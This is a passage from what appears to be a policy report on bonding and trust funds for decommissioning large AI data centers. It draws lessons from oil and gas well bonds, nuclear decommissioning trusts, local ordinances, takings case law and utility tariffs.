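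Boomhower used state administrative records to compare how small and large companies responded to Texas's bond requirement. The comparison tests for the judgment-proof problem, because a bond should change the behavior of companies with few assets much more than that of large ones. Texas phased in the requirement as companies renewed their licenses, which helps separate its effects from those of oil prices and other events that affected all companies at once.

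The results largely matched the theory:

- **Who left:** The burden fell on small companies, some of which left the industry.
- **Output:** Small companies produced less, but most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was expensive, and may have cost society more than it was worth.
- **Environmental harm:** Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small companies.

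The requirement seems to have worked even though the bonds were small. The Texas sums GAO described in 2019 were far below the cost of cleaning up most companies' wells. If the sums were similar in 2001, money from the bonds cannot explain most of the improvement. More likely, the riskiest companies could not get a bond at an acceptable price, and those that stayed took more care to keep theirs. Even a small bond could matter to the smallest companies, since $25,000 spread over two wells is $12,500 per well.

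These results help assess the industry's main objection to the 2024 federal rule. BLM received many comments that the new minimums were excessive and that small operators might be unable to get bonds, because insurers demand high premiums and a lot of collateral. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, has raised the same concern. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, Emerick (2025) questioned whether a similar proposal in New Mexico was practical for the surety market.

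Boomhower's results suggest that the objection is right about the effect on small companies but overstates the loss of production, since other owners can take over most wells worth running. But the federal increase, which raises the statewide minimum from $25,000 to $500,000, is much larger than anything Texas required and could drive out some careful small companies along with the careless ones.

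The objection is strongest against the flat sum. At the offshore rates for companies with the weakest credit, a $500,000 bond would cost roughly $30,000 to $42,000 a year. That is less than $100 a well for a company with 500 wells, but $6,000 to $8,400 a well for a company with five. The five-well company's bond would also exceed its total cleanup bill, unless all its wells were on one lease and it could use the $150,000 lease bond instead.

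A bond based on the number and condition of a company's wells would be easier on the smallest companies than the 2024 rule is, but would require far more from large ones. Utah is considering a related rule that would impose tougher requirements on companies with higher risks (Reynolds 2026, *The oil well bonding system is broken*).

### Lessons for data centers

Columbia Law School proposes oil and gas bonds as a model for data centers. The record of those bonds supports requiring a bond before construction, but not setting its amount the way oil and gas regulators have. A flat bond of $1 million would cover only 0.2% to 0.4% of the estimated cost of clearing the illustrative campus. A single statewide bond for all of a company's campuses would repeat the problem of blanket bonds. At 3% annual inflation, any fixed sum would also lose half its value in about 23 years.

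An aging data center campus could be sold to a financially weaker owner, as a well can. Columbia Law School proposes requiring the new owner to follow the same decommissioning plan and provide the same kind of financial assurance. The county should insist on seeing the new bond before the sale closes, because BLM rarely managed to get more money from companies later.

Data center owners would also be tempted to idle their sites. An owner that can earn 6% on its money gains about $15 million to $37 million for each year it postpones clearing the illustrative campus, less the cost of guarding it. A bond for the full amount, costing 4% a year, would cancel about two-thirds of that gain, while a $1 million bond would cancel almost none of it.

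An empty data center is less dangerous than an unplugged well, which can leak methane or pollute groundwater for decades. Once contractors have drained the fuel and coolants and removed the batteries, the buildings may be ugly and take up useful land, but they do little harm. A county could therefore require the owner to do that work immediately, then allow a few years to find a new use for the buildings.

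Ownership also differs, because much of the benefit in Texas came from moving production away from small, risky companies, while a few very large companies own or rent many of the biggest AI campuses. The closest equivalent to a small driller is a special-purpose company with no assets beyond its campus. An insurer would probably refuse to bond such a company without collateral or a guarantee from its parent company. A bond requirement might then make a financially stronger company responsible for the cleanup without changing who owns the campus.

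A worn-out well has almost no resale value, so its bond should cover the full cost of cleanup. Someone may buy a data center, but a county cannot count on that in a slump. The county could therefore require a bond for the full cost of removal and reduce it only after a buyer has posted its own bond and signed a binding agreement to reuse the site.

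## How nuclear decommissioning funds work

Most oil and gas bonds fell short because regulators never tied them to the cost of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, starts from that cost. It works like this:

1. The owner calculates a minimum amount from an NRC formula and updates it every year.
2. The owner sets up a trust that it does not control, or finds an approved guarantor.
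3. Electricity customers or the owner pay into the trust while the plant runs.
4. The owner reports the balance to the NRC at least every two years.
5. If the fund is behind, the owner adds money or a guarantee, and the NRC can change the payment schedule.
6. After the plant closes, the owner withdraws the money in stages to pay for the work.

### The minimum amount

The formula is in section 50.75 of the federal nuclear rules, NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. For a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, that produces between 1,200 and 3,400 MW of heat, the minimum in 1986 dollars is

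*$75 million + $0.0088 million × P,*

where *P* is the reactor's heat output in megawatts. A reactor with *P* = 3,000 needs $101.4 million. It would generate about 1,000 MW of electricity, since roughly a third of the heat becomes power, so it could supply the illustrative campus.

The owner then multiplies this figure by

*0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B,*

where *L*, *E* and *B* measure how much labor, energy and waste burial costs have risen since 1986. Short and Toyooka, in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, calculate these factors for the NRC. The table uses their 2024 draft figures for a Midwestern reactor with no regional burial site.

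| Cost | Weight | Cost relative to 1986 | Weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, materials and services | 0.65 | 3.34 | 2.17 |
| Energy and waste transport | 0.13 | 3.37 | 0.44 |
| Waste burial | 0.22 | 12.41 | 2.73 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **5.34** |

The minimum is therefore about $541 million. The final edition, by Short and Toyooka (2025), reports the same 9.5% fall in burial costs since 2022 as the draft, so its burial factor is probably the same.

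Waste burial made up 22% of decommissioning costs in 1986 and now makes up about half. An ordinary inflation adjustment would have missed most of that increase. The amount required also depends heavily on location. The same reactor would need about $404 million in Texas, which has its own burial site. In South Carolina, it would need $1.13 billion if all its waste went to the state's site, but only about $541 million if most went to a cheaper site in Utah.

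The formula accounts for changes in prices much better than for changes in the work required. Its estimate for pressurized water reactors is based on a 1978 study. According to a later NRC review, the agency did not use two cost studies produced between 1993 and 1996 to update the formula. An owner can submit an estimate for its own site, but only if it is at least as high as the formula's. In 2023, the owners of only four of the 93 operating reactors did so.

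The minimum also covers only radioactive cleanup. It excludes storing spent fuel and demolishing non-radioactive buildings, unless the demolition is necessary to end the license. A data center has only non-radioactive buildings, so all its clearance costs are of a kind the NRC formula mostly excludes.

### Who pays in, and who controls the money

The decommissioning trust must be separate from the owner's assets and outside the control of the owner and its affiliates. The NRC used to review trust agreements case by case when a plant changed hands, attaching conditions to each sale. In 1999 its commissioners asked for a general rule to make it more likely that the money would be available for decommissioning (NRC 2002).

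A nuclear plant owner can rely solely on a fund it builds up gradually only if it has a dependable way to collect the money. A traditional utility qualifies because its regulator lets it recover the cost through electricity rates. An owner also qualifies if its money comes from a charge that customers cannot avoid by changing suppliers. A company that sells its power on the open market usually has neither source of money, but it can pay the full amount at the start or combine a growing fund with a guarantee for the amount not yet saved.

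The NRC also accepts contracts in which electricity buyers promise to pay for decommissioning. The buyers must pay whether or not the reactor is running, and cannot use a force majeure clause to avoid paying. A county might want the same term from a data center tenant, because Oracle tried to use such a clause in New Mexico.

An owner that is not a traditional utility faces strict limits on how the trust invests:

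- The trust cannot buy the owner's securities or those of any other company that owns or operates a reactor.
- It can hold such companies indirectly, through a broad fund for example, but only up to 10% of its assets.
- The owner cannot choose individual investments or manage them from day to day, except in a fund that tracks a market index.

These limits protect the trust from a slump in the nuclear industry, when owners would be least able to replace lost money.

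The owner can use a surety bond instead of cash, but the bond has to pay its full amount automatically before it expires if the owner fails to replace it. Automatic payment makes it safer than a hazardous waste bond, which the regulator has to claim in time.

While a plant is running, the trustee must generally give the NRC 30 working days' notice before paying for anything beyond the fund's own expenses, and cannot pay if the NRC objects. Another NRC rule lets the owner spend 3% of the formula amount on planning. After closure, the owner can spend another 20% starting 90 days after it submits its plans, but it needs a detailed cost estimate for the site before it can use the rest. For the $541 million reactor, these limits are about $16 million for planning and $108 million for the first decommissioning work.

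These limits can delay useful work. Entergy, a large utility, removed two steam generators from one reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2000. In 2005 it removed two more from the other reactor, along with a reactor vessel head. It still had all of them in 2024, when it asked for an exemption to use trust money to dispose of them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC may allow ANO to use decommissioning funds for early disposal work* (2025). The obvious reason for the limits is that an owner who spends the fund early may have too little left at closure.

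In September 2026, the NRC proposed clarifying how owners may use these trusts, as part of a wider overhaul of reactor regulation (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Balances, reports and shortfalls

American decommissioning trusts held roughly $80 billion in the early 2020s. At $541 million each, 93 reactors would require about $50 billion. The comparison is rough because reactors differ, some of the money is for closed plants, and the formula leaves out large costs.

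Every two years, a plant's owner must report to the NRC the amount required, the amount saved, the payments still to come, and the assumptions about future costs and investment returns. Reports become annual when a plant is within five years of closing, has closed early, or is part of a merger. About five years before the expected closing date, the owner must also submit a preliminary cost estimate that accounts for site conditions. The NRC's newer licensing rules keep the two-year schedule, according to eCFR's *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements*.

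Regular reports are most useful after a market crash. When stock prices fell in 2008, many funds dropped below the required level, and in 2009 the NRC asked the owners of 18 nuclear plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls. The markets later recovered, which helped most funds. The shortfalls would have been much harder to make up if a similar slump had come just before several plants closed.

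A fund can also become adequate on paper without anyone adding money. The NRC generally lets owners assume that investments will grow by up to 2% a year after inflation. If a reactor that needs $541 million is about to close with $364 million in its trust, it is $177 million short. If the NRC extends its license by 20 years, the same $364 million is enough, because it should grow to $541 million by the new closing date. Relying on that growth is reasonable if the plant runs for another 20 years.

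### When a reactor closes early

Suppose the owner of the $541 million reactor plans for a 40-year life and pays in the same amount each year, after inflation. At a real return of *r*, saving a target of *T* over *n* years requires a yearly payment of

*T × r ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).*

At 2%, that comes to about $9 million a year. The table shows what happens if payments stop when the reactor closes and the owner waits for investment growth to make up the difference.

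| Reactor closes after | Fund at closure | Shortfall | Wait at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $98 million | $443 million | 86 years |
| 20 years | $218 million | $324 million | 46 years |
| 30 years | $364 million | $178 million | 20 years |
| 40 years | $541 million | None | None |

Halfway through the reactor's life, its fund holds only 40% of the money needed, because most of the investment growth comes later. The waits would be shorter with higher returns, but longer if decommissioning costs rose faster than inflation or if the owner used the fund to pay for guarding the site.

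The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally gives owners 60 years after closure to finish decommissioning, which is too short for the fund of the reactor that closed after 10 years to grow enough to cover the work. In 2026 the NRC proposed letting owners request more time through its normal exemption process.

Waiting also makes dismantling safer. Much of the radiation that endangers workers in a closed reactor comes from cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity about every five years. After 50 years, less than 1% remains. But the site stays closed to other uses during the wait, experienced workers leave, and the owner may no longer exist by then.

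### Vermont Yankee

Entergy closed the Vermont Yankee plant at the end of 2014 because it was losing money. The NRC had extended its license to 2032 only three years earlier. Entergy estimated that it would cost $1.24 billion to finish the job:

- $817 million for radioactive cleanup and ending the license
- $368 million for managing spent fuel
- $57 million for restoring the site

The trust held about $665 million, a little over half the total. Entergy planned to leave the plant in storage while the fund grew, and might not have finished decommissioning it until 2075.

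The formula's minimum for Vermont Yankee is well below Entergy's estimate. The plant was a boiling water reactor, for which the 1986 minimum is $104 million + $0.009 million × *P*. With its heat output of 1,912 MW as *P*, that is about $121 million. In 2024 dollars, the minimum would be about $495 million if all the waste went to the Texas site that Vermont shares, or $598 million if most went to Utah. Entergy estimated $817 million for roughly the same work in 2014 dollars, which would be even more in 2024 dollars.

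In January 2019, Entergy sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition and cleanup company, for a token $1,000. NorthStar took over the trust and responsibility for decommissioning, and agreed to finish everything except the spent fuel storage area by 2030. It estimated the total cost at about $811 million, including roughly $500 million for radioactive cleanup. NorthStar expected to save money by starting immediately, which would avoid decades of spending on guards, insurance and maintenance, and by using a team that could move from one closed plant to the next.

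The formula was about right by NorthStar's figures but far too low by Entergy's. Both sets of figures are company estimates, not final bills. Entergy had reason to estimate high because it was planning for a very long delay, while NorthStar had reason to estimate low because it had to convince regulators that the existing fund was enough.

A sale like this can lead to a site being restored decades earlier, but it moves the duty to decommission the site from a large utility to a smaller company funded mainly by the trust. If the work costs more than expected, that company may run out of money. Vermont therefore negotiated extra protection before it approved the sale, including up to $140 million of support from NorthStar's parent company.

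### Germany's 2017 settlement

German utilities had set money aside mainly as provisions in their own accounts. A provision records a future cost, but the company can use the cash for other things in the meantime. By 2015, the utilities had recorded provisions of about €38 billion for decommissioning and waste. They were also losing money as power prices fell and the government phased out nuclear power. (Compensation for the phase-out was a separate dispute.)

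In 2017 Germany's nuclear utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund, which took over the duty to pay for storing and disposing of their waste. The utilities remained responsible for dismantling their plants and packaging the waste. About €17.8 billion of the payment covered the expected cost, and about €6.3 billion was a risk premium of roughly 35%. By paying the premium, the utilities ended their liability for any further increase in storage costs.

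Environmental groups, including BUND and Greenpeace, objected that this capped the polluters' risk and left taxpayers with the rest. Storage costs are very uncertain because Germany has not yet chosen a permanent site for its most dangerous waste. It had hoped to choose one by 2031, but officials now expect the search to last until at least the 2040s. If storage cost twice the expected €17.8 billion, in the same terms, the fund would be €11.5 billion short.

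The commission that designed the settlement replied persuasively that a utility's unlimited liability is worth only what the utility can pay, and that the utilities' finances were getting worse. Taxpayers already faced the risk that a utility would go bankrupt, and the settlement gave them €24 billion in cash before that could happen. Jürgen Trittin, a Green politician and longtime opponent of nuclear power, was one of the commission's three chairs.

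Whether the settlement was good for taxpayers depends on how likely storage costs were to rise and how likely the utilities were to default. If costs double to €35.6 billion, taxpayers will lose about €11.5 billion under the settlement. Without it, their expected loss would have been larger only if there was at least a 32% chance that the utilities would pay nothing. That probability seems high for all the utilities together, so the critics seem right if costs double. But if costs rise by less than 35%, the public comes out ahead even if every utility would have paid in full. The premium was reasonable for a moderate overrun, but probably too low for a project with no chosen site.

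The same package of laws made parent companies liable for their nuclear subsidiaries' remaining duties, even after a corporate breakup. E.ON, one of the largest utilities, had planned to move its reactors into a new company but dropped the idea in 2015 when the government proposed this rule. The rule may be more useful for data centers than the €24 billion payment, because developers routinely put each campus in a special-purpose company.

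### What a data center rule could copy

A separate trust would work as well for a data center as for a reactor. The limits on its investments may matter even more, because a trust invested mostly in AI shares would lose value just as operators began to fail. If the trust followed the NRC's 10% limit, a halving of AI share prices would directly reduce its assets by no more than 5%.

Regular reviews would also be useful, with annual reports once a sale or closure is likely. Federal rules for storing spent fuel require a new funding plan at least every three years that accounts for spills and changes to the site. The owner cannot reduce its financial assurance until the regulator approves the new plan, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules. A state could set the same terms for data centers.

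A single national formula would be harder to copy for data centers. The NRC formula was written for large water-cooled reactors, and Short and Toyooka do not expect it to apply directly to small or advanced ones. In July 2026, the NRC proposed adapting its funding rules to other designs, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). Data center designs change much faster than reactor designs, so a formula based on today's racks and cooling equipment could be out of date within a few years.

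Gradual payments suit data centers even less, because a campus may close when its first chips wear out, long before its trust is full. Nuclear trusts also often rely on payments from customers of regulated utilities, while an AI company's customers can move to another cloud provider. Delaying cleanup gives a nuclear plant's radioactive cobalt-60 time to decay, but it would not help a data center much because leaking fuel tanks and old batteries become more dangerous with time.

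One federal agency also oversees a reactor owner until it ends the owner's license. No agency has comparable power over data centers. A county may issue the building permit, a state may regulate the generators and a utility may hold the power contract, but none of them necessarily tracks the owner's finances or can demand more money later. A state that wants a similar trust for data centers would need to put one agency in charge and make the operating permit depend on keeping the trust funded.

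## Decommissioning rules written for data centers

In 2026, South Carolina legislators proposed putting one state agency in charge of data center closures. Most existing rules come from counties and cities, which have just begun to write them. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local measures on data centers, 33 of them from 2026. Local governments usually acted because of noise, water use and electricity bills.

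### Which rules are in force

Of the four rules in the table, only Susquehanna County's is clearly law.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What starts the duty | What the owner must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania | Adopted | End of the site's useful life | Hazardous materials and contents, within 12 months |
| Mercer County, North Dakota | Proposed | 12 months out of use, with no plan to restart | All structures and foundations |
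| Harmony, Minnesota | Proposed | The city revokes the permit | Whatever the approved plan requires |
| South Carolina, S. 902 | Probably lapsed | End of operations | Structures and equipment above ground, unless a similar business moves in |

WVIA News' *Susquehanna County approves ordinance to prepare for possible data centers* (2025) reports that the county approved the first version of its ordinance in December 2025. A longer version, Susquehanna County's *Ordinance No. 2026-03* (2026), followed a public hearing in April. Mercer County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026), dated June 24, still has blanks where section references should go, so it is best treated as a draft. The City of Harmony's *An Ordinance Amending the City Code* is a fourth draft and has no ordinance number.

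Two South Carolina state senators introduced the *Data Center Siting Act* (S. 902) in February 2026, and it was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee that spring. Unfinished bills in South Carolina expire at the end of the two-year session, so its supporters would probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Other Pennsylvania counties have written similar rules. Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026), which the commissioners adopted on May 20, calls for financial security for decommissioning. Mifflin County (2026) included a separate section on decommissioning in an ordinance dated June.

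There seems to be no comparable rule outside the United States, although a condition attached to a single project could easily be missed. The European Union requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use, and equipment producers to help pay for recycling electronics, but neither law requires anyone to set aside money for clearing a site. Alberta comes closest, with financial security that covers the power plants at the Synapse campus but not the data halls.

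### When the duty begins

Susquehanna County gives the owner of a data center 12 months from the end of its useful life to decommission it, according to Columbia Law School. Useful life is hard to determine for a campus whose chips last about five years and whose buildings last 30 or more. Unless useful life is defined by activity at the site, an owner that has switched off its servers could argue that the buildings have decades left.

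Mercer County's test is easier to check. The owner must decommission a data center that has been out of use for 12 months in a row, unless it submits a plan to restart within another 12 months. The county can allow more time if the owner has a reasonable plan to reuse the site. This gives the owner a fair chance to find a buyer, but the draft doesn't define "in use", limit the number of restart plans or set a deadline for finishing the work. An owner could avoid decommissioning for years by keeping a few racks running. A shutdown order lasting more than a year would also count as time out of use, and the owner might be unable to promise a restart date.

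In Harmony, the duty begins only when the city revokes the operator's permit. A bankrupt operator would probably stop filing its annual reports, which would give the city grounds to revoke the permit. But the city would first have to send a notice, allow 30 days for a correction and hold a public hearing, and by then there may be nobody left to carry out the plan.

South Carolina's bill uses the phrase "cessation of operations" without defining it. The only deadline for finishing decommissioning would be the one in the operator's own plan.

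### What the owner has to remove

Mercer County's draft is the most demanding. It requires removing every structure and foundation and restoring soil and vegetation to federal conservation standards. South Carolina would let foundations and buried utility lines stay if they were safe, but it would make the operator clean up any contamination its operations caused. The Synapse estimate excluded that cleanup.

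Susquehanna County's definition of decommissioning, as Columbia Law School quotes it, covers "all hazardous materials and contents", including cabling and electrical components. Under that wording, the building itself could probably stay, which would reduce the bill for the illustrative campus to roughly $90 million to $230 million. This would deal with the dangerous items first but could leave the county with four million square feet of empty building.

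The definition of a data center matters as much as the list of required decommissioning work. Susquehanna County includes backup generators but treats a power plant that runs the site in normal operation as a separate use with its own approvals. If those approvals don't cover closure, the largest machines on the site could fall outside the decommissioning rule. Mercer County counts everything on the parcel except utility equipment as a single project, regardless of who owns it. This approach suits campuses where different companies own the buildings, chips and generators.

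Susquehanna County also exempts data centers built before its ordinance took effect, unless the owner later makes a major physical change. The exemption matters little in a county preparing for its first large data center, but a similar one would exclude most data centers in a place like northern Virginia.

### How much money the owner has to secure

Mercer County's draft calls for a bond, letter of credit or other assurance "as required by" its board of commissioners. It sets no amount and doesn't mention salvage value. The board could therefore demand the full cost of clearing a site, or accept a token sum from a developer it wants to attract.

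Harmony's draft puts an operator in default if it fails to maintain its financial assurance, but no clause requires the operator to provide any. The nine items an applicant must submit do not include a decommissioning plan either. The city would have to require both as conditions of each permit.

One township has much firmer rules, which require a bond or escrow payment of 150% of the estimated decommissioning cost, including the cost of enforcement, and a review of the amount every two years.

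South Carolina's bill has the most detailed terms of the four. A data center would need a certificate from the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to open. Only sites above 10 MW would have to file a decommissioning plan. The plan would describe the removal work, its cost and its timetable, although a "general framework" would be enough. The bill doesn't require an independent engineer to prepare the cost estimate.

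The bill is unclear about who must provide security. It applies the requirement to sites of 11 to 50 MW "and" to larger ones "at the commission's discretion". If that discretion covers both groups, the commission could excuse any site. If it covers only the larger sites, those of 11 to 50 MW would always have to provide security, while a 1,000 MW campus would do so only if the commission required it.

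If the commission did ask for security, the amount would equal the estimated cost "without multipliers", less salvage value, and the operator could phase it in over five years. The next table applies these terms to the high estimate for the illustrative campus. It assumes that the ban on multipliers rules out a contingency, that the estimate includes selling the chips for 1% of their original price, and that the operator provides the security in equal yearly steps.

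| Terms applied, one after another | Security |
|---|---|
| Full estimate, with 65% contingency | $614 million |
| No contingency | $372 million |
| Less $300 million of salvage value | $72 million |
| Campus closes after year 2 of the phase-in | $29 million |

The state would hold less than 5% of the full estimate. Each term has a plausible purpose. A phase-in, for example, lets a new company put off the expense until it has more revenue, but it leaves the site least protected in the years when a project with too few customers is likely to fail.

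The salvage credit could do the most damage, because an estimate that the chips would sell for 1.3% of their original price would reduce the required security to zero. The state might then find that a lender had the right to the chips, or that nobody would buy them.

An investment-grade company could instead provide a corporate guarantee without setting any money aside. The bill does not require the company to replace the guarantee if it loses its investment-grade rating. The same weakness left coal states relying on self-bonds from bankrupt companies.

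Fines would only partly make up for weak security. The maximum fine for a site above 50 MW would be $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, while the owner of the illustrative campus could gain $15 million to $37 million a year by delaying. The fine might therefore persuade a solvent owner to act, but a bankrupt owner would leave it unpaid along with its other debts.

Counties could set stricter decommissioning rules than the state, because the bill bars stricter local rules only on other subjects. However, the commission could refuse to apply a local law that it found "unreasonably restrictive", so a developer could ask it to waive a county's requirement for a larger bond.

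### Updates and changes of owner

None of the Mercer County, Harmony and South Carolina texts requires updates to the cost estimate. Mercer County's draft requires an annual report on construction and expansion plans, but not on closure costs. Inflation would therefore reduce the real value of the security every year, even if the campus never grew.

Under the South Carolina bill, a company that bought a site for continued use as a data center would take over the decommissioning duty once the commission approved. The commission could insist on seeing the buyer's security first, but the bill doesn't require it to. The bill also doesn't address the sale of the special-purpose company itself, which could replace a strong parent company with a weak one without changing the name on the certificate.

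The table of contents in Mercer County's draft lists a section on ownership, but that section is missing from the text. Land use permits generally pass to a new owner with the property, so a buyer would probably inherit the duty to clear the site, but not necessarily the seller's bond.

### Promises in local contracts

A city can also get closure terms by contract, often in return for a tax break. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten such agreements, most of which it obtained through public records requests.

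Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new building at its data center from property tax for 15 years. If operations stop for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100% of the exempted taxes for that year and the two before it, secured by a lien on the property. If the exemption were worth $10 million a year and operations stopped in year 10, the city could recover up to $30 million of the $100 million it had given up.

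This gives the owner a reason to keep the site open or sell it to someone who will. But the money replaces lost taxes, and the agreement does not require anyone to clear the site. The lien may also be worth little if a construction lender has an earlier claim. Marysville's agreement lets the developer transfer its obligations to an affiliate or a buyer of its assets without the city's approval, and then releases the developer, so the company that owes the money in year 10 might have very little to pay with.

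In St. Louis, the developer has to produce a decommissioning plan if the site is vacant for more than a year. This is probably too late, because a company that has abandoned a building has little reason to pay for a plan, and the terms provide no money to carry one out. St. Louis may still be negotiating parts of the agreement, so it could still require the plan at the start of the project.

Other agreements contain terms that would work better for decommissioning, although their drafters wrote them for other purposes:

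- Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a letter of credit behind the developer's $20 million of community payments. The developer also has to assign its obligations to a buyer before it transfers the property.
- Frederick County, Maryland, requires lenders that could force a sale of the property to rank their claims behind the county's position. Its agreement binds later owners, and transfers need the county's written approval.
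- Cedar Rapids, Iowa, treats a foreclosure as a default if the new owner does not join the agreement.

A contract can also make it harder for a city to protect itself later. DeKalb, Illinois, agreed that ordinances it passes after approving a data center campus will not apply to the developers unless they choose to accept them. If DeKalb adopts a decommissioning rule, the developers could ignore it.

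The city of Warrenton, Missouri, takes legal title to the computing equipment and leases it back to the developer. This unusual arrangement exempts the equipment from property tax. The city should make sure that the lease obliges the developer to take the equipment back at closure, or it could end up owning several thousand racks of obsolete servers.

### Untested enforcement and Prince William County's directive

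Nobody knows how well any of these terms would work. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data center that had closed, so the Federation concludes that enforcement is largely theoretical. Data centers have closed before, including the small San Diego facility, but there is no case in which a local government had to make an unwilling or bankrupt owner clear a large site.

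One local official advised other governments to approve a decommissioning plan at the same time as the data center. A government has the most influence then, because the developer cannot build without its consent.

Prince William County, Virginia, is starting much later, after many data centers have already been built. On June 23, 2026, Deshundra Jefferson, who chairs its board of supervisors, put forward a directive for staff to develop a decommissioning policy. It covers the removal and recycling of equipment, environmental protection, security, jobs and redevelopment, according to Potomac Local. Staff are to recommend timelines and estimate the cost to the county, while the county attorney's office examines the legal issues.

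The directive starts a study but does not impose a bond. At the same meeting, Roger Yackel, a resident who had worked with such bonds at a previous company, urged the board to require them as part of project approvals. That would help with future projects, but for existing ones the county may have to wait until an owner asks for something, such as permission to expand.

### Legal limits on local rules

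State and local governments can generally regulate land use to protect health and welfare, and Columbia Law School considers this enough authority for decommissioning rules. But local powers vary. Virginia's counties have only the powers the state grants them, so the attorney's review in Prince William County matters. GovTech's *North Texas Counties Continue Weighing Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that county leaders in Texas have limited options for regulating or halting data centers. Texas counties generally cannot zone land, so a contract attached to a tax break may be their best way to obtain a bond.

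Pennsylvania municipalities can regulate data centers but cannot ban them, according to The Keystone. Its report on West Rockhill Township includes a warning that a developer who applied before the township's new rules took effect would not have to follow them. County ordinances in Pennsylvania generally apply only where the municipality has no land development ordinance of its own. Franklin County offers its amendment as a model for municipalities to adopt, which could help extend the rules to places the county ordinance does not cover.

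A developer might object that data centers need a bond while warehouses and factories do not. The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires governments to treat similar parties alike, but for ordinary business regulation a court asks only whether the rule is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. Columbia Law School expects such a challenge to fail because data centers use resources heavily and need cleanup. That seems right, since a county can point to hundreds of diesel generators and large banks of batteries, which a warehouse does not have.

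The more serious limits concern what a government can demand in exchange for a permit. The Supreme Court developed two tests from the Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation:

- **Essential nexus.** The condition must serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state could not make a couple give the public a path across their beachfront in return for permission to rebuild their house, because the path did not address the problem the new house would cause.
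- **Rough proportionality.** The size of the demand must fit the project's likely impact. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city in Oregon had not shown that a larger hardware store would create enough extra traffic and flooding to justify taking part of the owner's land.

In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended these tests to demands for money. Some state courts still applied them only to conditions that officials set case by case, and exempted those that a legislature had written into a general rule. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court unanimously ended that exemption. George Sheetz wanted to put a manufactured home on his land in California, and the county charged him $23,420 for road improvements under a standard fee schedule. The Court did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of properties has to be tailored as closely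 as a demand on one owner.

A decommissioning bond differs from the fee in *Sheetz* because the county keeps nothing if the owner clears its own site. A court might therefore treat the bond as ordinary regulation and not apply the two tests. A county would be unwise to rely on that outcome, especially if it demands cash.

A well-designed bond should pass both tests anyway. It is clearly connected to the permit because it pays to remove what the permit allowed the developer to build. Proportionality depends on the amount. An independent engineer's estimate for the site would be strong evidence that the amount is proportionate, but a flat $500 million bond for every data center would be very hard to defend for a 20 MW building. A county that requires 150% of the estimate should explain the extra 50%. The 65% allowance in the Synapse plan is a useful precedent because van Wijk tied it to the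 early stage of the design.

A narrow bond is also more likely to pass these tests. If a county required the bond to cover ten years of lost tax revenue as well as site clearance, it would have trouble showing that the revenue was related to its reasons for requiring a permit. It could more safely put the revenue requirement in a tax agreement, as Marysville did, because no developer is entitled to a tax break. Mercer County's draft makes a development agreement a condition of the permit, so a developer could argue that the agreement's terms were not voluntary and had to meet the same tests.

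### Cost and competition between counties

Developers' main practical objections are that financial security is expensive and that a county that requires it will lose projects to its neighbors. Taft makes both points about cash escrow.

A decommissioning bond is a real but small cost for a large campus. Even a $614 million bond would cost the illustrative campus about $25 million a year, and local tax breaks can be worth as much. Cedar Rapids expects to rebate about $529 million to its data center developer over 20 years, or roughly $26 million a year. The projects differ in size, but a city offering that much could reasonably ask for a bond in return.

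The objection is stronger for small or new operators, whose bonds cost more. South Carolina's exemption for sites of up to 10 MW is a sensible response. For larger sites, a county could keep the early cost down by accepting security for each building as it goes up.

Competition for data centers should matter less than developers suggest when they choose between distant sites. Developers put access to power first, because a year's delay costs them far more than a bond. Counties are also less eager to host data centers than they were. The National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans did not want a data center built near them.

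Two neighboring counties may share the same transmission line. If only one requires a decommissioning bond, a developer could avoid that cost by building in the other and still get the same power. A poor county that needed the tax revenue might well drop its bond requirement to win the project, even though its residents would be the least able to pay for a cleanup. A statewide minimum would prevent this within a state, and counties could still require more for unusually hazardous sites.

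## Power plants and grid lines built for data centers

A county's bond covers only the site, so it does not protect a utility's other customers from the stranded cost of lines, substations and power plants built for the campus. Their main protection is the large load tariff, the approved terms on which a utility serves very large electricity customers.

### How a utility's spending reaches other customers

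A state regulator sets a utility's rates so that it can recover its costs and earn a return for its investors. For a new line, customers pay roughly this much each year:

*operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × unpaid balance.*

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for the illustrative campus. It plans to recover the money in equal steps over 30 years, with a 7% return on whatever remains unpaid. When the campus closes at the end of year 5, $833 million is still unpaid. It then usually reaches other customers like this:

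1. The utility asks the regulator to keep the $833 million in its rates.
2. The regulator considers whether the spending was prudent when the utility made it. Building for a customer with a signed contract would normally pass.
3. The remaining customers pay about $92 million in the first year, made up of $33.3 million of depreciation and $58.3 million of return. If two million customers shared this equally, each would pay $46.

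The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes this as the typical approach. A regulator may also let the utility write off the line faster, which shortens the period of risk but raises bills sooner. Some states let utilities refinance the unpaid cost with low-interest bonds. Either way, customers pay most of it. The utility's investors usually lose little, and they earn a return on whatever the utility builds, so the utility has reason to believe an optimistic forecast.

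The unpaid balance is the most that other customers could lose. If a factory moves in and uses the same substation, they may lose nothing. A power plant is easier to reuse than a line to a remote campus, because its owner can sell the output to anyone on the grid.

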